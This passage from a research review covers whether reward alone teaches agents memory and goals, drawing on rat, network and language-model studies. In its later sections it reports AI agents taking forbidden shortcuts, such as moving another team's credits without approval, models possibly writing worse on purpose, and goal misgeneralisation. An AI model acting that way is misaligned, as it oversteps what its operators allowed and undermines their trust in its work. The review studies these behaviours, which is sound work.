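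The model was tested on a version of the 1-2-AX task with two extra letters as distractors. It had two memory slots, the smallest number that can solve the task. A correct response earned a reward of 1 when the symbol was an X or a Y and 0.25 otherwise. Over 40 training runs of 20 million steps each, the model reached optimal performance when λ was between 0 and 1, and did best with values near the upper end of that range. With λ at 0 it did only slightly better than the best possible agent without a memory, and with λ at 1 it did worse still.

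This is the clearest evidence for the gating school's claim, because it shows that reward alone can train both a gate and the responses that depend on it. But the model had advantages a brain would not have. It stored a separate set of preferences for every combination of current symbol and memory contents. With eight symbols and two memory slots that can each hold any of them, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, so the model could visit each one many times in 20 million steps. At one symbol per second, a run of that length would take a person about 230 days.

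The model did fail on a harder task, and its failure resembled people's. In a 1991 experiment, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland showed people a long series of letters and asked them to respond to each as quickly as possible. Hidden rules generated 85% of the letters, and the other 15% were random. People responded more slowly to letters that broke the rules, although they usually could not state the rules. With practice they became sensitive to patterns that spanned two or three letters, but even after 60,000 letters they were not sensitive to patterns that spanned four.

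Todd and colleagues rewarded their model for predicting the next letter, and it too learned the regularities of two and three letters but not those of four. A third memory slot made no difference. Additional slots make it more likely that the crucial letter is in memory, but they also multiply the number of combinations to learn about. In the 1-2-AX task, a third slot would raise the number from 512 to 4,096 and a fourth to 32,768. When Todd and colleagues averaged the model's performance over training runs of one to ten million steps, each further slot brought less improvement. They concluded that people may be able to hold only a few things in mind because learning to use more is too hard. Soni and Frank later reached the same view with a more biological model. The comparison with people is only qualitative, since the best number of slots depends on how long the model trains and on its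 use of a table.

### Rats in a corridor

*Learning to use working memory* (Lloyd, Becker and colleagues, 2012) describes rats that a group at Bristol trained on almost exactly the corridor task. The experimenters guided a rat to the left or the right, and the rat then ran along a central arm and had to choose the same direction at the end. Six rats needed between 17 and 25 sessions of about 36 trials to reach 85% correct in three sessions. That is roughly 600 to 900 trials to learn to use a single bit. Some of the difficulty may come from rats' natural tendency to alternate their turns.

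Lloyd and colleagues then gave an abstract version of the maze to two gating models with one memory slot each. One was an actor-critic, and the other used SARSA, which stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it towards the reward plus the value of the action the agent takes next. Both models learned the task from reward, and how long they took depended largely on the number of identical observations along the central arm. They learned faster than the rats when there were few of these observations and more slowly when there were many.

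The agreement in learning speed is weak support for the models, because Lloyd and colleagues had adjusted the settings to produce it. They did not adjust the settings to fit the second half of the experiment, in which the rats had to choose the direction opposite to the guided turn. The rats and the SARSA model both learned this reversed rule faster than the original one, although many of the model's runs took longer than the slowest rat. The actor-critic model's performance fell well below chance, and it took about as long to learn the reversed rule as the original.

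SARSA succeeded because it kept storing the guided turn while it relearned what to do at the end. The choice of direction comes just before the reward, whereas most of the gating choices come earlier. In the best-fitting SARSA model the traces faded almost at once, so the sudden errors after the reversal changed the final choice but barely affected the gate. When Lloyd and colleagues prevented the traces from fading, the advantage disappeared. In the actor-critic, preferences could grow without limit during the first phase and took a long time to reverse, and during that time the gate became unstable. An actor-critic with limited preferences relearned quickly. Small differences between two learning rules that use the same reward can therefore determine whether an agent keeps a useful memory.

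The models also solved the original task in more than one way. In some runs they learned to remember both guided turns, but in about 70% of the SARSA runs and 80% of the actor-critic runs they remembered only one. For example, a model might keep a right turn in memory but let the view of the central arm replace a left turn. At the end it turns right if it remembers a right turn, and left if it remembers only the arm. This earns as much reward as remembering both turns, so a trained agent's reward and choices don't show which solution it has found.

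In recordings from rats trained in this maze, many cells in the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex fired at different rates after left and right turns, but each did so only at particular places along the arm. This suggests that the brain's memory may not resemble a slot, and Lloyd and colleagues suggest that it could be a sequence of changing activity.

### A memory that stores without being taught

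If activity from past events continues by itself, reward does not have to teach the agent to store anything. *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (Zheng, Wolf, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a model of the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. Its working memory is a reservoir network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and never change. Each input sets off activity that lasts for some time, and training teaches later layers to read that activity.

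In the corridor, such a network begins with a usable trace of the cue, so p is already well above zero and reward only has to raise u, which largely removes the circular problem. But the trace fades and mixes with those of later events, so the designer has to choose connections that make it last long enough. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which reservoir networks outperformed gated ones on tasks that require memory of past events.

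Their model also has a learned filter that multiplies each input by a number before the input reaches the reservoir. Training lowers the number for any input that doesn't help the network predict reward, so the filter can block a kind of input that never matters. But the filter stays the same from one step to the next, so it cannot act as a gate in the 1-2-AX task, where the network should store an A and then hold it while other letters pass.

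The hippocampal part also stores memories automatically, saving the state of the reservoir with a label at the end of each trial. In the first experiment, the agent searched small mazes for a hidden target, and a code in its input identified the maze. When it returned to an old maze with the same code, it took fewer unnecessary steps than when the code had changed. In later experiments the codes differed, and the network had to learn from reward which old memories were relevant to retrieve.

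### Measuring memory apart from reward

None of these models shows whether a general recurrent network would learn to remember what a task requires. The network's score is not enough to tell, because a low score could mean either that the network has not stored the relevant fact or that it has stored the fact but does not use it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher, measures storage and use separately.

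Each task is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next symbol. The parity task has two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent's input includes every symbol, whether it is the agent's turn, and the number of steps remaining, but not the state. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if the number of 1s is even, and 0 otherwise.

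The state follows from the symbols the agent has seen, so it has nothing to guess at, only something to keep track of. And because the rules are known, Allchin can calculate the best possible result. On parity, an agent that has the last move and knows the state can always win. If the environment has the last move, the agent wins half the time. The best success rate is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

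Random play wins half the time, which is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 of the best possible win rate. Allchin reports all scores on this scale, where 1 is perfect play.

To see what the network remembers, Allchin trains a linear probe to read the true state from the network's activity. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The main network is a GRU, a recurrent network with learned gates that is similar to an LSTM. When Allchin trained it with the correct state as its target, it reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. The network can therefore hold the state, so if it doesn't learn to do so from reward, the problem is in the learning.

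Allchin compared two actor-critic methods. A2C, the weaker one, makes one update from each batch of experience. PPO reuses each batch several times while limiting how far the policy can move, and Allchin's version also uses the critic to estimate more carefully how much each action contributed. Allchin ran both methods with two ways of crediting steps for the final reward, either equally or with less credit for earlier steps. In a second task, the symbols form a binary number and the agent wins if the number is divisible by 3.

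| Training | Parity score | Parity probe gap | Divisible-by-3 score | Divisible-by-3 probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, less for earlier steps | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, less for earlier steps | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Trained on the correct state | | about 0.46 | | about 0.60 |

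On parity, A2C learned neither to win nor to remember. PPO's best score of 0.80 means it won about 60% of episodes, where chance gives 50% and perfect play 75%. It recovered less than half of the state information the network can hold. Each average comes from five runs, which varied a good deal, but the learning method clearly mattered more than how the reward was shared out. Allchin wrote down both hypotheses, and the rule for deciding between them, before seeing the PPO results.

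With five times as much experience, A2C's score on divisibility by 3 rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. On parity, which was harder despite having fewer states, its score stayed at 0.67 with a probe gap of 0.02.

The number of states still matters within a family of tasks. To tell whether a binary number is divisible by k, an agent has to track the remainder, which has k possible values. Allchin trained PPO on several values of k and compared it with the same learner given an extra loss that trained it to name the true state.

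| Divisor k | PPO score | Share of the reference probe gap | Gain in score from naming the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The decline is uneven, but at k = 11 the network learned less than a third as much from reward alone as it did when the state was also named during training.

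A trained network can also store the state without using it, as happens at the start of training. In one task, the agent had to make the sequence end in 1000. The probe read the state well, with a gap of 0.62, but the score was only 0.41. In a similar task, with 101 as the ending, Allchin altered the activity that represented the state and checked whether the agent's next choice changed accordingly. In the best run, the choice changed accordingly 47% of the time. In two of the five runs, it did so no more often than after a random alteration.

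### Why some things are hard to remember

Parity is hard because later symbols never make earlier ones irrelevant. Allchin uses the term permutation automaton for a task in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. If two histories lead to different states, they will still lead to different states after the same symbols are added to both. Reporting whether the last symbol was a 0 also takes two states, but it requires a memory of only one step, because each new symbol makes all the earlier ones irrelevant.

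In the parity task, an agent also earns no extra reward for remembering most of the sequence. If it has tracked every symbol except one that the environment chose at random, the missing symbol is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. Even and odd are therefore still equally likely, and the agent does no better than one that remembers nothing. In the divisible-by-3 task, the same agent has narrowed the remainder to two of the three possibilities. If it then has the last move, it can win half the time, compared with a third of the time if it remembers nothing and two thirds if it knows the remainder. Each improvement in memory therefore earns more reward, which may be why longer training helped A2C on that task and not on parity.

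Allchin's own explanation concerns the agent's early actions. Suppose the agent adds a 1 to a parity sequence and the environment later adds a random symbol. Unless the agent responds to that symbol, the total is now equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent did before. Its action can affect the reward only if it also controls all s remaining steps, which has probability ½ˢ, or less than one in a thousand when ten steps remain. For permutation automata in general, the learning signal for an early action has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to

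(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ

where c is the probability that the agent controls a step and σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity σ is 0. For divisibility by 5 it is about 0.81, so with c at ½ the limit falls to 37% of its initial size over ten steps and to 5% over thirty.

This is the chicken-and-egg problem in another form, since an early action matters to the reward only if the agent already keeps track of what comes after it. Learning may still be possible, because the bound assumes that the agent ignores the later symbols, and learning from late choices can still change the weights that the network uses at every step. On parity, an agent can even escape the bound with very little memory by remembering one random symbol and repeating it on its next turn, which cancels the symbol's effect. Allchin presents the bound as a possible mechanism and has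 not shown that trained networks meet its assumptions. Allchin used language models to help formulate the mathematics and reports checking the proofs by hand.

The classification itself predicted failures well. Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and labelled each before training. PPO failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and in 20 of the 50 others. Failure means that the probe's accuracy improved on guessing by less than half of the possible amount. Other thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 gave much the same result, as did a more flexible probe. The 20 failures among the other automata are unexplained.

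These failures usually reduced the agent's reward. Among the 106 automata whose state the network did not learn, the median score was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85. A high score does not prove that a network remembers the state, but in this sample networks rarely scored well without remembering it.

Such tasks may not be common. Allchin extracted automata from seven records of real procedures, including loan applications, hospital billing and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and PPO learned all of them. The checksum of a product barcode, in which every digit affects the result, gave a permutation automaton with 20 states, and PPO learned almost nothing about its state. The seven automata only approximate the procedures they came from, but they suggest that an agent can do many ordinary tasks while forgetting most of what has happened.

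The 1-2-AX task belongs with these easier cases, because each new digit makes the previous digit irrelevant. The memories that Todd and Lloyd used also cannot track parity. Slots that can only keep an old symbol or copy a new one cannot count a long run of 1s, because eventually every slot either holds a 1 or never changes. These gating models have therefore succeeded at learning when to replace an item, which is a large part of working memory but not all of it.

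### What a prediction loss adds

An agent that learns to predict its next observation has an error to learn from at every step, even if reward comes only at the end. The network can therefore learn to store information before it has learned to act on it. But this only works if the observations depend on the information the network should store. When Allchin trained networks on a parity task to predict the symbols, memory did not improve, because half of the symbols were random and the agent chose the rest.

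In a second experiment, on divisibility by 5, the agent saw an extra symbol at each step. With probability β the symbol identified the true state, and otherwise it was random. The network also had to predict this symbol before it appeared. When β was 0, the symbol was always random, and the network did about as poorly as without it, scoring 0.50 with a probe gap of 0.14.

With β at 0.1, the score rose to 0.93 and the probe gap to 0.47, as high as when the true state was named in training. With five states, a random symbol is right a fifth of the time, so the extra symbol matched the true state in only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of steps, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

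Most of the improvement came from seeing the hints. A network that saw the same symbols but trained without the prediction loss scored 0.90, with a probe gap of 0.38. The loss helped more on sequences of 65 to 128 steps, longer than any in training, where it raised the score from 0.61 to 0.80. Prediction therefore helped the network learn a count that still worked on longer sequences, where the count learned from reward and hints alone often failed. These figures come from five runs on one task.

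Greg Wayne and colleagues at DeepMind had already used this idea in 2018 in MERLIN, an agent whose memory learned by predicting observations. They argued that when much of the environment is hidden, an agent needs to store the right information in a usable form as well as have a large memory, and that reward trains this poorly. Allchin's experiment supports their argument in a case where the right information is known exactly. It also shows a limit of prediction, which teaches a network to remember only what later observations reveal.

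By the definition used here, an agent with a prediction loss no longer learns from reward alone. An agent that sees hints but has no prediction loss still learns from reward alone, and the hints raised its score on divisibility by 5 from about 0.5 to 0.90. Instead of adding a learning signal, a designer may be able to change the task. In another test, Allchin gave the agent an extra action that left the state unchanged, so that it could stop once it reached a winning state. The score rose from 0.50 to 0.89, although the probe gap rose only from 0.17 to 0.27.

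### Capacity, exploration or credit assignment

Lack of capacity does not explain the failures of the recurrent networks. The same GRU holds the state perfectly when its training includes labels for the state, and adding a third memory slot to the model of Todd and colleagues did not help.

Too little exploration explains the gating models' failures better than it explains those of Allchin's agents. An untrained gate seldom keeps a cue through a long delay, so the agent rarely gets the experience it needs to learn to use the cue. In Allchin's tasks, the environment supplies random symbols half the time, and agents visited over 93% of the states on average. They failed to learn even though they had experienced nearly everything they needed.

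That leaves credit assignment, which one of Allchin's experiments tests directly. The agent received the final reward plus a reward at each step that depended on the value of the hidden state before and after the step. The probe gap rose to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on divisibility by 3, about the same as when the agent learned from reward and an additional loss for naming the true state (0.28 and 0.36). Since the added signal was still only a number, reward can teach the state if it arrives at the right moments, but designing such a reward requires already knowing the state.

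PPO learned more than A2C from the same final reward, which complicates this conclusion because it means the difficulty depends on the algorithm as well as the task. Allchin's PPO both reused its data and estimated credit more carefully, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from better credit assignment and how much from more effective optimisation.

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Tianwei Ni and colleagues (2023) drew a related distinction between how far back an agent has to remember and how long its actions take to affect the reward. They found that transformers, which can access earlier observations directly, helped agents use an observation from 1,500 steps before, but did not help them learn which early action had led to a late reward.

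In these terms, the corridor is mainly a test of memory for an agent that keeps its whole history, because the cue appears whatever the agent does. For a gating model it is also a test of credit assignment, because storing the cue is one of the model's own actions and earns nothing until much later. The gate keeps memory small and protects it from distraction, but the model has to learn from reward how to use it. The models of Todd and Lloyd show that this can work over short delays, when the agent needs to keep one or two items and can discard the rest. Over longer delays those models learned more slowly or failed. When every event changes what the agent should remember, reward alone sometimes taught the network the state, as it did with PPO on divisibility by 3, but it failed to do so in most of the permutation automata that Allchin generated.

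## Whether trained agents change course when an outcome loses its value

An agent can learn exactly what to remember and still act only from habit, like the corridor agent that keeps walking to the peanuts after it has had its fill of them. Outcome devaluation can expose such a habit and is in some ways easier to run on a program than on a rat. However, much of the evidence comes from experiments that changed something other than an outcome's value.

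### Running the test on an artificial agent

The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment in which people learned two routes, went through a relearning phase and then chose between the two starting points. The test for agents has a similar three-phase structure. In the corridor with peanuts on the left and chocolate on the right, the experimenter waits until the agent turns correctly, then places it at the end of the left arm several times and gives it peanuts with a reward of 0. The agent makes no turns in this phase, so it gets no direct experience of turning left and receiving a reward of 0. The experimenter then freezes the weights, returns the agent to the start, shows it the left cue and gives no reward.

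The second phase could change the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the outcome's value. In many artificial agents the actor and critic share part of a network, so teaching the critic about peanuts can also disturb the actor. A good control is an exact copy of the agent that goes through the same phase with chocolate losing its value instead of peanuts. If both copies get worse at every turn in the maze, the extra training has done general damage. If each copy starts to avoid only the arm that leads to its own worthless food, the change depends on the outcome. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing identical copies, which is impossible with people.

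A recurrent network can still learn after its weights are frozen. A network like the one Wang and colleagues trained receives its last reward as an input, so a single unrewarded turn may change its next choice. The experimenter can avoid this by removing that input or counting only the first turn. Clearing the network's memory before the test is riskier, because it could erase what the network learned about the peanuts, which may be stored in its activity. Likewise, starting a new conversation with a language model erases any change that depends on the text of the current one, but not a change in the weights.

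It also matters whether the agent learns of the devaluation by being told, by observing the change, or through further training. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. One group received a shock after the face, another watched someone else receive it, and a third was only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted equally to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock did not react. An agent might likewise respond to an announcement that peanuts are worthless but ignore its own experience of worthless peanuts, or the reverse. An announcement is the weakest test for a language model, because the model may treat it as an instruction to stop.

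### A simulated agent with habits and goals

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, simulated devaluation with a robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot sees its surroundings through a camera and receives a reward of 1,000 at the left exit or 500 at the right. After it has learned to go left, the left exit becomes worthless.

Before each movement, the model forms an "intention", a short list of numbers that a policy network turns into an action. It estimates the intention in two ways. The habitual estimate depends only on what the robot has seen. For the goal-directed estimate, the model searches for an intention whose predicted result looks like a goal image. Each estimate has an uncertainty σ, and the model gives more weight to the more certain one:

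z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

where z₁ is the habitual estimate, z₂ is the goal-directed one, and each weight w is 1/σ². If the habitual estimate has a σ of 0.1 and the goal-directed one a σ of 0.2, the weights are 100 and 25, so habit contributes 80% of the intention.

Training minimises the sum of three errors. One comes from reward, one measures how badly the model predicts present and future images, and one measures the gap between the habitual and goal-directed estimates. Reducing that gap makes the habit resemble what the goal-directed system would do. With practice, the habitual estimate becomes precise faster than the goal-directed one, and the model can stop its search earlier.

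Han and colleagues trained agents for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps before the devaluation and examined the first two runs after it. Agents given the two shorter training periods clearly shifted towards the right exit, but the shift was less obvious after the two longer ones. Some agents set off towards the left exit and then turned back.

This resembles what happens with overtrained rats, but the designers supplied much of the goal-directed behaviour. The model learns from prediction errors, not from reward alone. Han and colleagues wrote the rule that sets its goal, which is always an image it remembers from the best-rewarded place. To simulate the devaluation, they switched this image from the left exit to the right one, so the agent did not have to work out that the left exit was no longer worth visiting. Its weights also kept changing during the test. The simulation mainly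 shows how strongly a habit can resist a new goal. This resistance grows with training, a result that nobody set by hand.

In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues froze the weights of trained agents and gave them new goals, such as reaching a place in the middle of the maze or seeing as much red as possible. The agents usually succeeded, although they had not been trained with rewards for these goals. They could use old movements for new purposes because they could predict images. Han and colleagues note, however, that such an agent may fail to reach places its habits do not cover.

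Other models produce the same effect of training in different ways. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a simulated agent with separate habitual and goal-directed controllers changed its behaviour at once if devaluation came after 40 trials, but not if it came after 240. In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, past choices instead bias the agent towards a habitual action from the start of each decision. A model's agreement with the rat data is therefore weak evidence that animals use the same mechanism.

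### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reward alone to train agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

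An agent's score can hide this failure because the moved coin is often on the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving the coin leaves its value unchanged, so the experiment does not test devaluation. It shows what the agent's behaviour depends on, but not whether the agent would stop if that thing lost its value. The agent might represent the end of the level as an outcome, or it might only tend to run right. Langosco and colleagues found that even the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned a direction and the critic a location. Their networks were also not recurrent, so the experiment does not directly test the claim that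 memory makes reward sufficient.

Another of their games comes closer to devaluation. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys worthless. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed their reward. They had learned to pursue keys, a means to the reward, and kept doing so when they already had enough. However, they had never encountered surplus keys in training, so they would have had to infer that these were useless.

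### What reward leaves open

Reward could not have taught the CoinRun agent to prefer the coin to the end of the level, since the two always came together. Suppose that the coin is somewhere else in a fraction α of training levels, and that an agent that ignores it still collects a fraction b of these coins by accident. Compared with a perfect player, the agent loses a share of the reward equal to

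α(1 − b)

If α is 0.02 and b is 0.555, the loss is about 0.009, or less than 1%. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of the level during training, and the agents learned to look for coins anywhere in a level. Mazes were harder, because agents trained to find cheese near one corner kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

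Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the risk is general. If the levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute make up no more than a fraction ε of training, an agent can pursue the substitute everywhere and still come within ε of the highest possible reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training need not produce such an agent, as the 2% result shows.

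Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training gives it more levels of that kind. In their grid worlds this worked better than choosing levels at random, although some agents still learned the wrong goal. The method needs levels where the intended goal and the wrong one call for different actions, and the reward in those levels must be correct. Reward can then teach the intended goal, but success depends largely on which tasks are chosen, as it did for the networks that learned to plan.

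Reward can also produce consistent preferences in choices that training did not determine. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, including colours and shapes it had never seen. They gave each object a single score. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

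The agents' preferences depended on which features they learned most easily and on the order of training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. When Brown and Young trained an agent on one goal and then on another, features of the first goal kept some of their value even if the second object lacked them. This shows that rewarding a new goal may leave the old one in place. It does not count as failing a devaluation test, because the first object was absent during the second stage and the agent could not learn that it had become worthless.

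### A devaluation experiment for language models

A language model's training text describes how people act when an outcome loses its value, including in devaluation experiments, so the model might reproduce this behaviour without having learned to act for the outcome itself. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this problem with a study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers how a person would score after reading these texts. The models predicted the rise and the fall, and their approximate sizes. GPT-4's answers therefore cannot show whether it was in an anxious state or was continuing the text predictably.

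Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment that takes this into account but have not yet run it. They want to use an agent to study compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for devalued outcomes more often than healthy people do. The two competing explanations are that the patients have weak goal-directed control and that repetition has made their habits too strong. De Wit and colleagues failed five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining them, which counts against the second explanation.

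In the proposed experiment, a language-model agent earns rewards for its responses to cues. One copy gets brief training and an identical copy gets long training. The experimenters then either set the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase, without comment, or tell the agent that the outcome is worthless. The test gives no feedback. If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two accounts predict different results:

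| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Keeps responding after both | Keeps responding only after long training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Poor knowledge | Good knowledge |
| Silence the path from cue to response | Still responds for the worthless outcome | Stops responding for it |

The first two tests could give misleading results, because the expected results already appear in published descriptions of habits. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore ask other models to forecast the results. They would also test a "told copy", which reads a description of the training instead of going through it. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, the experiment cannot show that experiencing reward had any effect beyond that of reading the description.

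They also warn that devaluation tasks are simple enough for an agent to solve in many ways. Researchers can therefore infer little about the underlying process from behaviour alone, as the different models of rat habits also show. The experiment relies mainly on silencing the path from cue to response, because the input stays the same and text about habits cannot explain a change. But researchers must be able to separate that path from goal-directed control, which Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge is rarely possible in current networks.

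*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) has been cited as evidence that a language model can learn in a goal-directed way. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a text version of the two-step task, with 20 rounds in each run. GPT-3's choices fitted the model-based pattern, but a few fixed responses could explain them, as they could for the recurrent network. GPT-3 may also have read about the task, which dates from 2011. The study gives some evidence that GPT-3 used the link between actions and states, but it did not test whether GPT-3 changes its choices when an outcome loses its value.

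*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined the internal activity of a language-model agent as it moved towards a goal in a grid. The agent handled tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first. Probes could also decode its position, the goal's location and several planned moves from its activity. The probe results are better evidence of planning than the agent's choices alone, but they do not show that it would abandon a goal that was no longer worth reaching.

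### Whether a more valued outcome brings better work

If a language model works to bring about outcomes, it should perform better when it values the outcome more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94% of the rest.

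The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical incident reports for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each pair of prompts used one outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third. Other language models compared the two entries without being told which outcome went with which entry.

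The judges preferred the entry written for the more valued outcome 51.2% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. But telling the models directly to make a strong effort improved the result in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the judges preferred those entries 76.8% of the time on average.

This bears directly on instrumental action, because the value of the outcome changed while the task stayed the same. It counts against the idea that a model's stated preferences work as incentives. It is weaker evidence about outcomes that a model has learned to earn through its own actions, because the competition existed only in the prompt and the models had never experienced winning it. A model could also have treated the sponsor's promise as irrelevant.

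Entries did fare worse when winning would fund something harmful. The judges preferred them to entries written with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time. The models might have written worse on purpose to prevent the harm, but the words describing it might instead have triggered a learned reluctance, because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The result shows that naming a harmful consequence in a prompt can affect how well models write, but not that they chose how well to write by considering that consequence.

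### Whether agents take a shortcut because it works

An action can also depend on whether it leads to the outcome, which is the other half of Balleine and Dezfouli's definition. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied this with ten models working as agents on a computer. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It could reduce its use of the service and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

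In the basic version of the tasks, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210. They usually tried the official procedure first. In another comparison, the rules allowed the shortcut in both conditions, but it was useless in one. Agents took it in about 8% of runs when it helped and 0.5% when it did not.

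Instructions saying that success was critical had no such effect, and agents took the shortcut exactly as often as before. As in the writing experiment, there is no evidence here that models do more to reach an outcome when it is more important. But the shortcut was still forbidden and the agents rarely took it in either condition, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the best evidence in these two studies for instrumental action, because permission stayed the same and only the shortcut's usefulness changed. It does not show how the agents made the choice. Written accounts of office work describe people who find a workaround when the proper procedure fails and ignore tools that do nothing, so a model could follow this pattern without predicting the result of each action. Training on computer tasks might also have taught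 it to try another tool after an error message. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that their tests record behaviour and cannot establish motives.

The models also differed widely in how often they took shortcuts. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which an agent took a shortcut across all versions of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. When the official procedure was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. An agent that refuses a forbidden shortcut may still be able to predict that it would work, so a low rate of shortcuts is not evidence that a model is insensitive to means and ends.

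## How language-model agents hold a goal, compared with the brain models

A language-model agent keeps its goal mainly as text. A program sends the model the developer's instructions and a request, such as to fix a failing software test. The model writes a continuation, which may include a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The text the model can read in one call is its context window. The model's weights stay the same during the job, so if the agent is still working on the test fifty commands later, this is usually because the request, or a plan based on it, is still in the window.

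The context window can change as quickly as a working memory, but it is hardly selective. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program appends every thought, action and observation to the context, whether or not it matters for the task. In the corridor, the cue would still be in the context when the agent reached the junction. Such an agent does not have to learn what to store, which was so hard for the gating models over long delays.

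### Selection at the time of use

Since almost everything enters the window, selection happens when the model reads it. Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the current query q with the key kᵢ of each token so far, and the match determines how much of that token's value vᵢ it uses. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention to token i and the resulting output are

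aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Attention plays the role of PBWM's output gates, which determine when stored content affects behaviour. But the attention weights always add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose one token from the request matches the query with a score 5 points higher than every other token's. In a window of 100 tokens it gets 60% of the attention. In a window of 10,000 it gets 1.5%, and it would need a lead of 9.6 points to keep its 60%. This example shows how a goal can remain in the window word for word and still lose influence. It does not predict how any real model behaves, because real models have many sets of queries and keys and can learn to select more sharply. Zhou and colleagues give this dilution of attention as one reason for not keeping everything.

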